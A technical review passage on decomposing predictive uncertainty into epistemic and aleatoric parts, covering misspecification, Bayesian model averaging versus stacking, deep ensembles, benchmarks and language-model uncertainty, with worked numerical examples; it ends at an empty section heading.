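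*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three cases. A problem is "M-closed" if one of the candidates is the true process. It is "M-complete" if the analyst has a fuller model in mind but works with a list of simpler ones, for example to save computing time. It is "M-open" if the analyst knows that the true process is not on the list but cannot write it down. Most real problems are not M-closed. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) notes that a likelihood almost never describes exactly how the data arose. More data reduces the influence of a poor prior on the parameters but generally cannot correct a wrong likelihood.

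### The posterior settles on the nearest structure

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which variational inference uses to compare a posterior with its approximation, can also compare a structure with the true process. If g is the true distribution of an outcome and f is the distribution that a structure predicts, then

KL(g‖f) = ∫ g(y) · log(g(y) / f(y)) dy

This is the average advantage per observation, in nats, of forecasting with the true distribution instead of the structure's. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

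Each new observation y changes the log odds between structures S₁ and S₂ by log f₁(y) − log f₂(y). If g is the true distribution of the data, the average change is KL(g‖f₂) − KL(g‖f₁), because the terms that contain only g cancel. The average log odds therefore grow in proportion to the number of observations, however small the difference in divergence. If the structures have parameters, f₁ and f₂ use the best-fitting values. The posterior concentrates on the structure with the smallest divergence, even if that structure is badly wrong.

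For example, two structures predict normal outcomes with a noise variance of 4, one with a mean of 10 and the other with a mean of 12. The true mean is 10.98 and the true noise variance is also 4. Here, each structure's divergence from the truth is the squared error of its mean divided by twice the noise variance, which gives 0.12 for the first structure and 0.13 for the second. After 1,000 observations, the difference of 0.01 nats per observation adds up to expected log odds of 10, or about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the first structure. At those odds the second structure's weight is 0.000045, so the between-structure variance is 0.000045 × 2², or about 0.0002, while the squared error of the first structure's mean is 0.96.

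The between-structure variance of 0.0002 depends only on the odds and on the gap between the two predictions. If the structures also predicted 10 and 12 at a new input where the true mean was 30, the variance there would again be 0.0002.

The nearest structure by this measure may not have the most accurate mean, because the divergence compares whole distributions. Suppose outcomes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. A structure that has the right mean but a variance of 1 has a divergence of 0.81. A structure that has the right variance but a mean of 2 is nearer, with a divergence of 0.5.

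The nearest structure over the training data may also predict poorly at the input of interest. In the example with structures A, B and C, suppose A is the nearest over the training inputs as a whole and the true mean at the input of interest is 13. The current weighted forecast of 11.6 has a squared error of 1.96, and the epistemic term is 4.13. With unlimited data from the same source, all the weight moves to A. If A still predicts 10, the squared error rises to 9 while the epistemic term falls to zero.

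### When two structures are equally wrong

In the two-structure example, the log odds vary between data sets, so odds of 22,000 to 1 are only the central figure. The standard deviation of the log odds is √n, which after 1,000 observations is about 32, three times the expected value of 10. The better structure gets a probability above 0.99 in 57% of data sets, but the worse one does in 32%. Only the other 11% leave any real doubt between them. With 100,000 observations, the worse structure has the higher probability in fewer than 1 in 1,000 data sets.

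Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, analysed the extreme case in which two structures are equally wrong. A coin is fair, but the analyst compares only a structure with a 0.4 probability of heads and one with a 0.6 probability. On average, the data favour neither. However, each head in excess of the number of tails multiplies the odds for the 0.6 structure by 1.5, and in 1,000 tosses an excess of 32 heads or tails is typical, which gives odds of about 430,000 to 1 for one structure over the other. Both structures keep a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 in 27% of data sets with 1,000 tosses, and in fewer than 1% with a million. The between-structure variance of the probability of heads starts at 0.01 and almost always falls to nearly zero as tosses accumulate, although the favoured structure's probability of heads is still wrong by 0.1.

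Yang and Zhu's main concern was evolutionary trees. Biologists infer which species are most closely related by comparing DNA sequences, and Bayesian programs give so many branchings a probability of 100% that biologists commonly report only the lower figures. Some must be spurious, because different models of DNA change can support conflicting trees with near certainty from the same data. In one simulation, some DNA sites changed faster than others, but the analysis assumed a single rate. With sequences of 10,000 sites, it rejected the true tree at the 1% level in 25% of data sets and accepted a wrong one in 17%, even though the true tree was the least wrong candidate and the analysis would have favored it with enough data. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich et al., 2020) reports similar overconfidence in prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience.

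This behaviour does little harm when the competing structures make the same predictions, but it distorts the epistemic term when their predictions differ, as they do for the two coin structures.

In *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2020) propose stabilising the weights by computing them on about 100 bootstrap data sets and averaging the results. They prove that for two equally wrong structures, the ordinary posterior probability of either one tends to 0 or 1 at random as the data set grows. The averaged probability instead tends to a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 if each bootstrap set is as large as the original, and to one half if the sets are suitably smaller. They suggest a default of N^0.95 records per set for a data set of N records, or about 700 for a data set of 1,000. When one of the structures is right, the averaged weights express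 slightly too much doubt about which one it is.

Another remedy, which Jewson reviews, is to raise the likelihood to a power w below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. It was designed mainly for parameters, whose posterior can also be too narrow. If a structure assumes a noise variance of 1 and the true variance is 4, its 95% interval for the mean contains the true mean only 67% of the time, and w = 1/4 restores the right width. But in general, one power cannot correct the intervals for every parameter. For the two structures above, w = 1/4 would reduce the expected log odds from 10 to 2.5, which is odds of about 12 to 1, but the expected log odds would be back at 10 after 4,000 observations.

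### How bias turns into noise

When a model estimates its own noise variance, the missing error usually reappears in the noise term. Let the true outcome be y = f + ε, where ε has mean 0 and variance σ². The model predicts a mean m and a noise variance v. Training on the normal likelihood minimises the average of

(y − m)² / (2v) + (log v) / 2

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = average of (y − m)². Substituting f + ε for y and expanding the square gives

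v = (f − m)² + σ²

because the cross term 2(f − m)ε averages to zero. The fitted noise variance is therefore the true noise plus the squared error of the mean. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, derived this result for neural networks that output both a mean and a variance. The derivation treats m as fixed. If a flexible network also fits the noise in its training data, the residuals shrink and v can be too small instead.

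In the running example, structure A predicts 10 where the true mean is 13. If A lets the noise variance differ between inputs and there are plenty of data nearby, its fitted noise variance at this input is 13, the true noise variance of 4 plus the squared bias of 9. The analyst then reports an aleatoric variance of 13 and an epistemic variance of 0. The total correctly gives the expected squared error of a forecast of 10, but the split suggests that no better model could improve the forecast. If A instead assumes the same noise variance at every input, the fitted value is 4 plus A's average squared bias over all inputs. If that average is 1, the reported variance is 5 everywhere, so at this input even the total is wrong.

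Zhang and colleagues try to remove the bias by estimating the noise in each training outcome, with the constraint that these estimates average to zero. For uniform noise and a large data set, their estimate tends to σ² + Var(f − m) instead of σ² + E[(f − m)²]. The correction removes an error that is the same everywhere, but it doesn't help when the mean is 2 too high on half of the inputs and 2 too low on the rest.

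In *Anchoring Aleatoric Uncertainty* (ICML 2026), Li, Qiu and Shi object that both terms of the usual variance split come entirely from the model's own outputs. They divide the expected risk into four terms, which they call model variance, model bias, optimal spread and Bayes risk, and define aleatoric uncertainty by the discrepancy between the best possible predictor and the observed label. The bias term separates misspecification from the other terms, but it cannot be measured outside simulations because the best possible predictor is unknown.

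### What a deep ensemble leaves out

In *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) used data with a known true curve to test the effect of bias. The curve goes through more than seven full waves between x = 0 and x = 0.4, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth further right, where the noise is large. They trained a deep ensemble of ten networks, each of which predicted a mean and a noise variance. On the left, the networks failed to fit the waves and counted the resulting error as noise. Their errors were also similar, so their disagreement, which is the epistemic estimate, stayed low where the forecast was worst.

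A neural network can in principle represent such a curve, so the failure can occur even when the model family contains the true curve. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the failure to limited data and regularisation, meaning techniques that keep a network from fitting noise. Regularisation makes the trained networks more alike, which lowers the variance, but it also pulls them all away from the true curve, which raises the bias.

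Their second argument concerns the variance itself. A trained network depends on the data set D that it happened to receive and on random training choices γ, such as the starting weights. The law of total variance splits the variance of its prediction into

Var(ŷ) = E_D[Var_γ(ŷ)] + Var_D(E_γ[ŷ])

The first term is "procedural" variance and the second is "data" variance. The members of a deep ensemble share one data set, so their disagreement measures only the procedural variance. To estimate both parts, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 data sets and trained ten networks on each. The table compares this reference estimate with some of the eight methods they tested. The bias is the average deviation from the true curve, in the units of the outcome.

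| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 records | Epistemic variance, 500 records | Bias, 100 records | Bias, 500 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.190 | 0.119 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.127 | 0.097 |
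| HMC | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.179 | 0.129 |

With 100 records, the deep ensemble's variance estimate was about a sixth of the reference variance. Its standard deviation was about 0.08 (the square root of 0.007), well below its bias of 0.147. Bootstrap ensembles did no better, even though they train each member on a resampled data set and so should include some data variance.

Jiménez and colleagues also say that all the methods they evaluated gave estimates below the reference, but their table contradicts this. With 100 records, three of the eight methods gave estimates above it, and HMC's was about 50 times the reference. They attribute the high Bayesian estimates to a failure to learn the curve, and HMC's noise estimates were also far off. Their advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds is therefore unsafe when the model fits badly.

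The reference measures how much predictions would vary if someone repeated the whole study, so it differs from a posterior variance, which describes the uncertainty that remains given one particular data set. Both ordinary deep ensembles and exact Bayesian inference can be criticized for ignoring bias, but only the ensembles can be criticized for ignoring data variance, because an exact posterior accounts for scarce data.

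*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies to the argument about bias with an impossibility theorem. If a model is "epistemically calibrated", its spread contains no information about the outcome beyond what its mean provides, so the spread cannot encode the bias. On this view, it is unreasonable to fault the spread for omitting the bias, and a calibrated model can be trusted locally. This defence applies only if the model is calibrated, and a misspecified model may not be.

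### Wider lists and stacking

The obvious remedy is to consider more candidates and make them more varied. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (Steel, 2017) describes a study of whether capital punishment deters murder. When the researchers varied four kinds of assumption, the estimated number of lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9. A researcher who considered only a few similar models could have reported a precise estimate of either sign.

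*On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles* (Kahle and Zipoli, 2022) shows the same effect in networks that predict the energy of two atoms from the distance between them. Kahle and Zipoli trained eight networks on ten distances. Beyond the training data, networks with the same activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input, made similar errors. At large distances, some activation functions led to energies that were too low and others to energies that were too high. When Kahle and Zipoli assigned activation functions to the units at random, the predictions spread out much more. The extra spread is a better warning, but nothing ensures that it matches the error. Adding more candidate structures also doesn't stop the posterior from concentrating if the true structure is still missing.

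Another remedy is stacking, with its weights chosen to predict held-out data. In Yao and colleagues' version, the weights maximise

(1/n) · Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ · p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Sₖ)

where y₋ᵢ is the data set without observation i. The sum over structures is inside the logarithm, so the score rewards a good combination. Bayesian model averaging scores each structure separately over the whole data set, and therefore looks for one winner.

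Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference with outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidates have the right variance, but their means are the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The table shows each method's result with unlimited data; the stacking weights are approximate.

| Method | Weights | Mean forecast | Squared error of the mean | Between-structure variance |
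|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 1 on the candidate with mean 3 | 3.0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Stacking | 0.6 on mean 3, 0.4 on mean 4 | 3.4 | 0 | 0.24 |

Stacking gives the better forecast, but its between-structure variance does not measure ignorance. The stacked mean is exactly right, yet the variance is still 0.24, and more data will not reduce it. A weight of 0.6 means that the candidate is useful in the mixture, not that it has a 60% chance of being true. Using stacking weights in the variance formula therefore measures disagreement within the mixture, which can be larger or smaller than the squared error of the mixture's mean. If the true mean were 12, stacking would put all its weight on the candidate with mean 8, and the variance would be zero even though the squared error would be 16.

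Stacking has other advantages for prediction. Adding a second copy of a candidate leaves the stacked forecast unchanged, whereas in Bayesian model averaging it doubles the candidate's prior weight unless the analyst adjusts the prior. In one of Yao and colleagues' simulations, stacking did better than Bayesian model averaging in large samples even though the largest of the 15 candidate regression models was the true one. This happened because vague parameter priors distorted the posterior weights. With very small samples, stacking was unstable.

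Theory supports stacking most clearly in M-complete problems, where the analyst could in principle describe the truth. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, prove that stacking then tends towards the forecast a Bayesian would choose. The result does not extend to M-open problems, because they have no specified true distribution under which to define convergence.

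### Estimating the error from outcomes

Another approach measures the model's error against real outcomes instead of inferring it from disagreement among models. The average squared error on held-out data includes both the noise and the model's error, but repeated measurements for the same input can separate the two. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) uses two independent outcomes for each input.

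Consider a yield model that receives each field's soil type but doesn't use it. Half the fields have a soil type with a true mean yield of 6 tonnes, and half have one with a true mean of 10. The noise variance is 1 in both. If the model is calibrated, it predicts a mean of 8 and a variance of 5 for every field, and 4 of that variance comes from not using soil type. Suppose the grower harvests two plots in every field. The covariance between the paired yields is 4, because the noise is independent between plots and doesn't affect it, as in Goda's estimator. Subtracting it from the predicted variance of 5 leaves the true noise variance of 1.

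Foglia and colleagues train a network to predict the first outcome, then to predict the second given the first. If a high yield on the first plot raises the forecast for the second, the model has failed to distinguish inputs that differ. They prove that for a calibrated model, the predicted covariance between the two outcomes equals the variance of the true means among the inputs the model doesn't distinguish.

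The method needs two separate outcomes for each input. If an analyst has only one and uses it twice, the covariance is 5 and the method returns the total variance. The two outcomes must also be independent given the recorded inputs. If both plots share an unrecorded cause, such as a local hailstorm, the method counts its effect as model error. Laboratories can often repeat an experiment, and Foglia and colleagues tested the method on wind-tunnel and acoustic measurements, but an analyst cannot get a second outcome for the 1986 oil market. The estimate also relies on calibration, so it is unreliable at inputs unlike any that the analyst has measured.

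### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that the posterior variance is not meant to include these errors. Written in full, the epistemic term is Var(E[y | x, S, θ] | D, M), where M is the candidate list together with its priors and likelihoods. It measures the analyst's remaining uncertainty on the assumption that M contains the truth. Yang and Zhu acknowledge this position, which attributes the extreme tree probabilities to the "user error" of leaving out the true model. On this view, the remedy is to check the model, for example by comparing data simulated from it with the real data, and to extend the list if they differ.

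Jewson reviews a second defence, which does not assume that any candidate is true. Among all distributions q over the parameters, the ordinary posterior is the one that minimises

E_q[−log p(D | θ)] + KL(q‖prior)

The first term rewards fit to the data and the second penalises departures from the prior. On this reading, the posterior is a reasonable compromise even when every model is wrong, provided the analyst accepts the log-likelihood as the measure of fit. But Jewson notes that the resulting intervals no longer have their usual coverage, so this argument justifies the update but not the reported uncertainty.

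The reply is correct about what the formula computes. It also means that the epistemic term cannot tell a user how far the forecast may be from the truth, which is often what the user wants to know. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, make the difference explicit. They judge a forecast under a "reference posterior", the one that follows from the prior and likelihood that actually generated the data. For squared error, the expected loss of a forecast a is

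noise + variance of the true mean under the reference posterior + (reference mean − a)²

They call the last term the "deployment gap". If the weights on A, B and C were the reference posterior, an analyst who used only structure A would report an epistemic variance of 0.5, but the expected squared error beyond the noise would be 6.69, which is 4.13 plus a deployment gap of (11.6 − 10)² = 2.56.

Wizgall and colleagues also reject defining epistemic uncertainty as the squared distance from the true answer. If the true mean were 10, structure A's forecast would have no error, but the analyst couldn't know that. Their definition avoids this problem but requires the reference posterior, which is available only when researchers generate the outcomes themselves. With real data, an analyst can report the posterior variance along with the candidate list it assumes, and use held-out outcomes to check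 whether the forecasts miss by more than the stated variance allows. If the noise estimate has absorbed the bias, the stated total variance can pass that check even though the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is wrong. Only repeated measurements or a better structure will reveal that error.

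## Do the two estimates behave as they should in tests?

A forecast can have the right total variance but divide it wrongly between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Researchers therefore test the split by varying one source of uncertainty at a time and checking how both estimates change.

| Change | Noise estimate should | Epistemic estimate should |
|---|---|---|
| More training data relevant to the input | stay about the same | fall |
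| An input unlike the training data | stay about the same, unless outcomes there are noisier | rise |
| Noise of known variance added to the training labels | rise by that variance | rise only slightly |

Added label noise should raise the epistemic estimate, because noisier records are less informative about the mean. Researchers often expect the estimate not to change, which is only approximately right. If the noise variance on the dry wheat plot doubled from 1 to 2, the exact epistemic term would rise from 0.025 to 0.05 after forty years of records, and from 0.25 to 0.5 after only four. A correct estimate therefore responds visibly to added noise when data are scarce.

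### Why good calibration is not enough

Accuracy depends on the mean forecast, and calibration on the total uncertainty. In the running example, an analyst who reports a noise variance of 4 and an epistemic variance of 4.13 can give the same intervals as one who attributes all 8.13 to noise.

The total uncertainty can also be correct on average but wrong at every input. Suppose the mean squared error is 4 at familiar inputs and 8 at unfamiliar ones, with equal numbers of each. A method that reports a variance of 6 at every input passes a check of the average. *JUCAL* describes how this happens in ensembles of classifiers. For example, too much regularisation usually makes an ensemble overestimate noise and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. The standard correction, temperature scaling, applies one constant to the averaged forecast, so it can't raise uncertainty at some inputs while lowering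 it at others.

*JUCAL* instead uses two constants, one that rescales every network's scores before they become probabilities and another that stretches or shrinks the differences between networks. On text classification tasks, this reduced the log-loss by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. The constants are chosen to give the best predictions on held-out data, so the method can find the right balance only if that data includes inputs where the networks disagree.

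A calibration score can favour the method with the worse noise estimate. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, classified Reddit comments by emotion. Three to five people had labelled each comment. They put four kinds of final layer on the same fixed language model and trained each layer on the majority label. The last column gives the rank correlation, across emotions, between the noise estimate and how often the annotators disagreed.

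| Method | Calibration error | Correlation with annotator disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Single final layer | 0.061 | 0.27 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.077 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.080 | 0.36 |
| Stochastic-gradient sampler | 0.248 | 0.56 |

The two columns rank the methods in opposite orders. The calibration error treats the majority label as the truth, so if three of five annotators choose "joy", a forecast of 0.6 for joy counts as underconfident even though it matches their opinions. But the correlations cover only 23 emotions, and the 95% interval for the highest correlation runs from 0.14 to 0.84, so the order of the methods by correlation is uncertain.

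### The 2024 benchmark

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), the standard reference for these tests, reimplemented 19 methods and tested them on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of them produce a distribution of predictions, which the entropy formula can split into a noise term and an epistemic term. Images with a high noise estimate usually had a high epistemic estimate too. The rank correlation between the two terms was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

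Some correlation between the two estimates is legitimate, because ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet and a network therefore has less experience with them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable part by correlating the networks' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among human annotators, and got at most 0.45. That figure may be too low, because a limited number of annotators gives only a rough measure of ambiguity, but it is far below 0.78.

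They also tested each kind of uncertainty separately. For epistemic uncertainty, the task was to tell ordinary photographs from corrupted ones. The best method measured the distance between an image's internal representation and those of the training images (the Mahalanobis distance). It had an unfair advantage because its training included corruptions of the same severity, and its lead disappeared at the next severity level. Disagreement between sampled networks, the theoretically recommended measure, was often not the best detector. However, the task is an imperfect test because blur removes information that no model could recover, which should raise the noise estimate too.

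To test the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, Mucsányi and colleagues compared them with how much annotators disagreed about each image. The rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.46 for almost every method. The Mahalanobis distance was not correlated with disagreement, which is desirable in a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Its correlation with the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction was only 0.15, so the two measures together can distinguish strange images from ambiguous ones. However, the distance cannot serve as the epistemic term in a calculation because it is not a variance.

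The best method also depended on the data. For nine of the 13 tasks, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation below 0.5. Much of the research on separating the two kinds of uncertainty uses CIFAR-10 or even simpler images.

In 2026, Christensen and colleagues ran a cleaner test of unfamiliarity by leaving three categories out of the training data and checking whether the epistemic estimate could pick out images from them. The aleatoric estimate was often the better detector, although the definitions imply the opposite.

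### Why do epistemic estimates shrink as models grow?

*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) proposes two principles that any epistemic estimate should satisfy. The estimate should fall as the training set grows (the data principle), and it should rise as the model becomes more flexible, because a more flexible model leaves more parameter settings plausible (the model principle).

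They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The hidden layers ranged from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024, and the training sets from 0.5% of the available images to all of them. Moving to the next larger training set or the next smaller network should lower the average epistemic estimate, and the table shows how often it did.

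| Method | Larger training set (MNIST / SVHN / CIFAR-10) | Smaller network (MNIST / SVHN / CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100% / 92% / 77% | 0% / 0% / 12% |
| Deep ensemble | 100% / 88% / 42% | 0% / 17% / 15% |
| Conflictual ensemble | 100% / 97% / 98% | 96% / 98% / 100% |

Dropout and ordinary ensembles mostly satisfied the data principle, except for ensembles on CIFAR-10, and almost always violated the model principle. Fellaji and colleagues attribute the failures to poor approximation of the posterior, because they prove that under the exact posterior the mutual information falls on average as data are added. Their proof averages over data distributed as the model predicts, so a prior that fits the real data poorly could also cause some of the rises in mutual information.

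The model principle is less reliable than the data principle. It holds in linear regression with known noise if every added coefficient has the same prior as the others. With ten records, uncorrelated predictors, and noise and prior variances of 1, the average epistemic term rises from about 0.45 with five coefficients to 0.91 with ten. But the principle can fail when the noise level is not fixed. In the wheat forecast, adding soil moisture explained so much of the variation that the epistemic term fell from 0.025 to 0.018. And if a wider model only divides one effect among more weights, with a narrower prior for each, the exact term does not change. An estimate that falls as the model grows therefore suggests an error but does not prove one. It is most suspicious for very small training sets, where Fellaji and colleagues also found abnormally low values and where a large network is unlikely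 to have learned much.

The proposed remedy, the conflictual ensemble, slightly biases each network towards a different category, equivalent to adding one invented example for every twenty real ones. The networks then disagree when data are scarce, and the bias matters less as data accumulate. The method satisfies both principles almost perfectly. However, it was built to create disagreement, and its average epistemic estimate on CIFAR-10 was 0.51, against 0.10 for the ordinary ensemble. Without an exact posterior, we can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth. The score for detecting unfamiliar images rose from 69% to 74% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 88% to 86% on MNIST.

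*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) offers an explanation for the shrinkage. If an analyst draws models from the posterior in the running example, averages them in groups of ten and treats each group as a single model, the variance between groups is 4.13/10, or about 0.41. The other nine tenths of the epistemic term is variance within the groups, which a comparison between groups can't detect. Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, their predictions for unfamiliar images differed less, and the groups became slightly worse at detecting such images.

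Kirsch's hypothesis is that a large network already works like such a group. Its many units compute partly separate predictions, and its later layers average them, so ten large networks agree because each has averaged away its internal disagreement. To look for this disagreement, Kirsch took one very wide network and trained ten masks, each of which kept a different part of it. The resulting sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. This evidence is suggestive at best, because training rewarded the masks for being different, and the comparison was with wide networks, whose disagreement had already shrunk. Kirsch says the results fit the hypothesis but do not prove it.

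Internal averaging should also turn epistemic uncertainty into apparent noise. If half of a network's internal predictions are 0.9 and half are 0.1, the network outputs 0.5. An ensemble of such networks would estimate 1 bit of noise and no epistemic uncertainty, but the correct values are 0.469 and 0.531 bits. Christensen and colleagues instead found that both estimates fell as networks grew, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation. Larger networks also make more confident predictions.

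Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million parameters, and the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest. They attribute part of the fall to the small number of networks in an ensemble. When the averaged forecast is confident, having few networks forces part of the remaining uncertainty to count as noise. For example, if the averaged forecast gives a 99.8% chance of "cat" and 0.2% of "dog", the epistemic share can be at most 22% with five networks and 55% with 50.

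This restriction applies only where the noise term is below 1/N bits for an ensemble of N networks, so larger ensembles narrow the range where it applies. In the experiments, the epistemic share rose as Christensen and colleagues added networks. They present the restriction as one cause of the shrinkage among others. A low epistemic share in a confident five-network ensemble is therefore partly due to the ensemble's small size.

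### How fast does the epistemic estimate fall with data?

In simple models, the epistemic variance is roughly proportional to 1/N for N training examples. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked whether neural networks follow a similar power law, N^γ, with some other exponent γ. The exponent determines how much more data is needed to reduce the estimate. If γ is −0.5, cutting the estimate to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data, compared with ten times under 1/N.

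Rosso and colleagues report power laws for dropout, deep ensembles and stochastic-gradient samplers on images, and for dropout in a small language model trained on modular arithmetic. The exponents varied unpredictably with the training set-up. The epistemic estimate even rose with more data when they combined dropout with an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss. The estimate stayed about the same when they fine-tuned Phi-2, a pretrained language model, perhaps because there was so little new data compared with the pretraining data.

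Many of the CIFAR experiments used only four training-set sizes, from 25% to 100% of the images. A fourfold range is too narrow to distinguish a power law from other smooth curves. The noise estimates often fell as well, although they should level off. Rosso and colleagues connect this with the correlation that Mucsányi and colleagues found, and cite later work by de Jong and colleagues that found similar results.

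The clearest result came from a small network that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points. Rosso and colleagues sampled its weights with HMC, using 12 training sets ranging from 100 to a million points. As the training sets grew, the noise estimate levelled off while the epistemic estimate kept falling, as they should by definition. A curve fitted to training sets of up to a few thousand points also predicted the epistemic estimate at much larger sizes.

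Rosso and colleagues conclude that even large data sets typically leave non-negligible epistemic uncertainty. The small HMC example can't establish this for large networks, and the evidence from dropout is weak because dropout variance can remain high in a simple model however many records there are. In their tests of model size, a variational method gave higher epistemic estimates for larger networks, but dropout did not, and dropout's estimates fell in one family of architectures.

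### A test on data without label noise

Chemistry allows an unusually direct test. A given quantum-mechanical method always assigns the same energy to the same arrangement of atoms, so the labels contain no random noise and the true noise term is zero. In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) trained ensembles of ten networks on such energies, with each network predicting an energy and a variance. They trained some ensembles only on 5,000 highly accurate calculations, and others first on 50,000 less accurate calculations that needed less computation.

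To test whether the "noise" was reducible, Tolloso and colleagues chose 500 new arrangements from a pool of 2,500 high-energy ones, added their accurate energies to the training set, and continued training. They chose the arrangements either at random or by the highest noise, epistemic or total estimate. Choosing by any of the three estimates gave a lower final error than choosing at random. The difference was 2.3 to 2.5 meV per atom for the pretrained ensembles, which started with an error of about 59, and 0.8 to 1.6 for the others, which started at about 75. Adding data where the noise estimate was high therefore removed error, which could not happen if that error were irreducible noise.

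The noise estimate was also unstable. As training on the accurate energies continued, the networks fitted their training examples more closely and predicted smaller variances. Their predicted variances shrank for new molecules too, although the errors there did not. After 100 rounds of fine-tuning, the predicted noise variance was 10 to 100 times smaller than the squared error on unfamiliar arrangements. The epistemic estimate changed much less, which kept the total uncertainty from falling as far. Fine-tuning for 100 rounds is extreme, though, since Tolloso and colleagues' rule for choosing the final networks stopped it after one to three.

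The study also shows that an uncertainty estimate can be good enough to choose what to label next and still be far too small to use as a variance. On arrangements with higher energies than those in training, every estimate ranked the errors better than it did on familiar arrangements, but the calibration error of the total variance was about four times as large for the ensembles trained from scratch and seven times as large for the pretrained ones.

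### Training the noise and the epistemic parts separately

Some of these failures come from learning the mean and the noise at the same time. The usual loss divides each record's influence on the mean by the variance predicted for that record. If a network starts by predicting a variance of 100 in some region, records there have a hundredth of the influence they would have at a variance of 1. The network may then never learn the mean in that region, and its noise estimate would continue to include the resulting errors.

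Yi and Bessa (2026), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, a paper at the ICML conference, train the parts in turn:

1. Fit a network to the mean alone.
2. Keep the mean fixed and train a second network on the squared residuals, to estimate the noise variance.
3. Keep the noise variance fixed and sample the weights of a Bayesian network, which gives a new mean and the epistemic term.

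Steps 2 and 3 can be repeated, and two rounds were enough in Yi and Bessa's experiments. They tested the method on simulated materials under deformation, where they knew the true noise. Compared with joint training using the same sampler, the method reduced the calibration error of the epistemic estimate most when data were scarce, from 0.176 to 0.135 with 50 training sequences and from 0.022 to 0.020 with 1,000. The loss used in step 2 also affected the noise estimate. With 50 sequences, the distance between the estimated and true noise distributions was 0.021 with their loss, and 0.036 and 0.043 with two existing losses.

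Their test on real data used photographs of faces with several labels each, which give an independent measure of the noise. The estimated noise distribution was closer to the true one than under joint training, at a distance of 13.5 rather than 20.4. But intervals that should have contained 95% of the values contained only 55%, compared with 50% under joint training. In another test, on images that differed from the training data, both estimates rose, and Yi and Bessa acknowledge that only the epistemic one should have. Step 2 assumes that the mean is unbiased, so the first network's squared error still counts as noise where that network fits badly.

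### Language models

A language model that spreads its probability over many answers may not know the right one, or the question may have several right answers. Total uncertainty is a reasonable measure of ignorance when every question has exactly one correct answer, but not for a request such as "name a prime number below ten", which has four. A model that knows all four and picks among them evenly has 2 bits of uncertainty, and so does a model that guesses evenly among four numbers without knowing which are prime.

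According to Grünefeld and colleagues, Tomov and colleagues (2025) found that existing estimators become almost random once there is a non-trivial amount of aleatoric uncertainty. In question answering, aleatoric uncertainty means that a question has several valid answers. A good score on a benchmark where each question has only one valid answer is therefore weak evidence that a method has isolated epistemic uncertainty.

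Grünefeld and colleagues tested a shortcut they developed, which estimates the epistemic term from how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the model's parameters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the sum of the noise and epistemic estimates was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the epistemic estimate did close to chance. This is discouraging because a fact that a model has not learned is the standard example of epistemic uncertainty. They suggest that sensitivity to parameters is more informative when plausible answers conflict than when the model only has to recall a fact. The shortcut also treats all parameters as equally uncertain, so other estimates of the epistemic term may not fail in the same way.

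### Checks a practitioner can run

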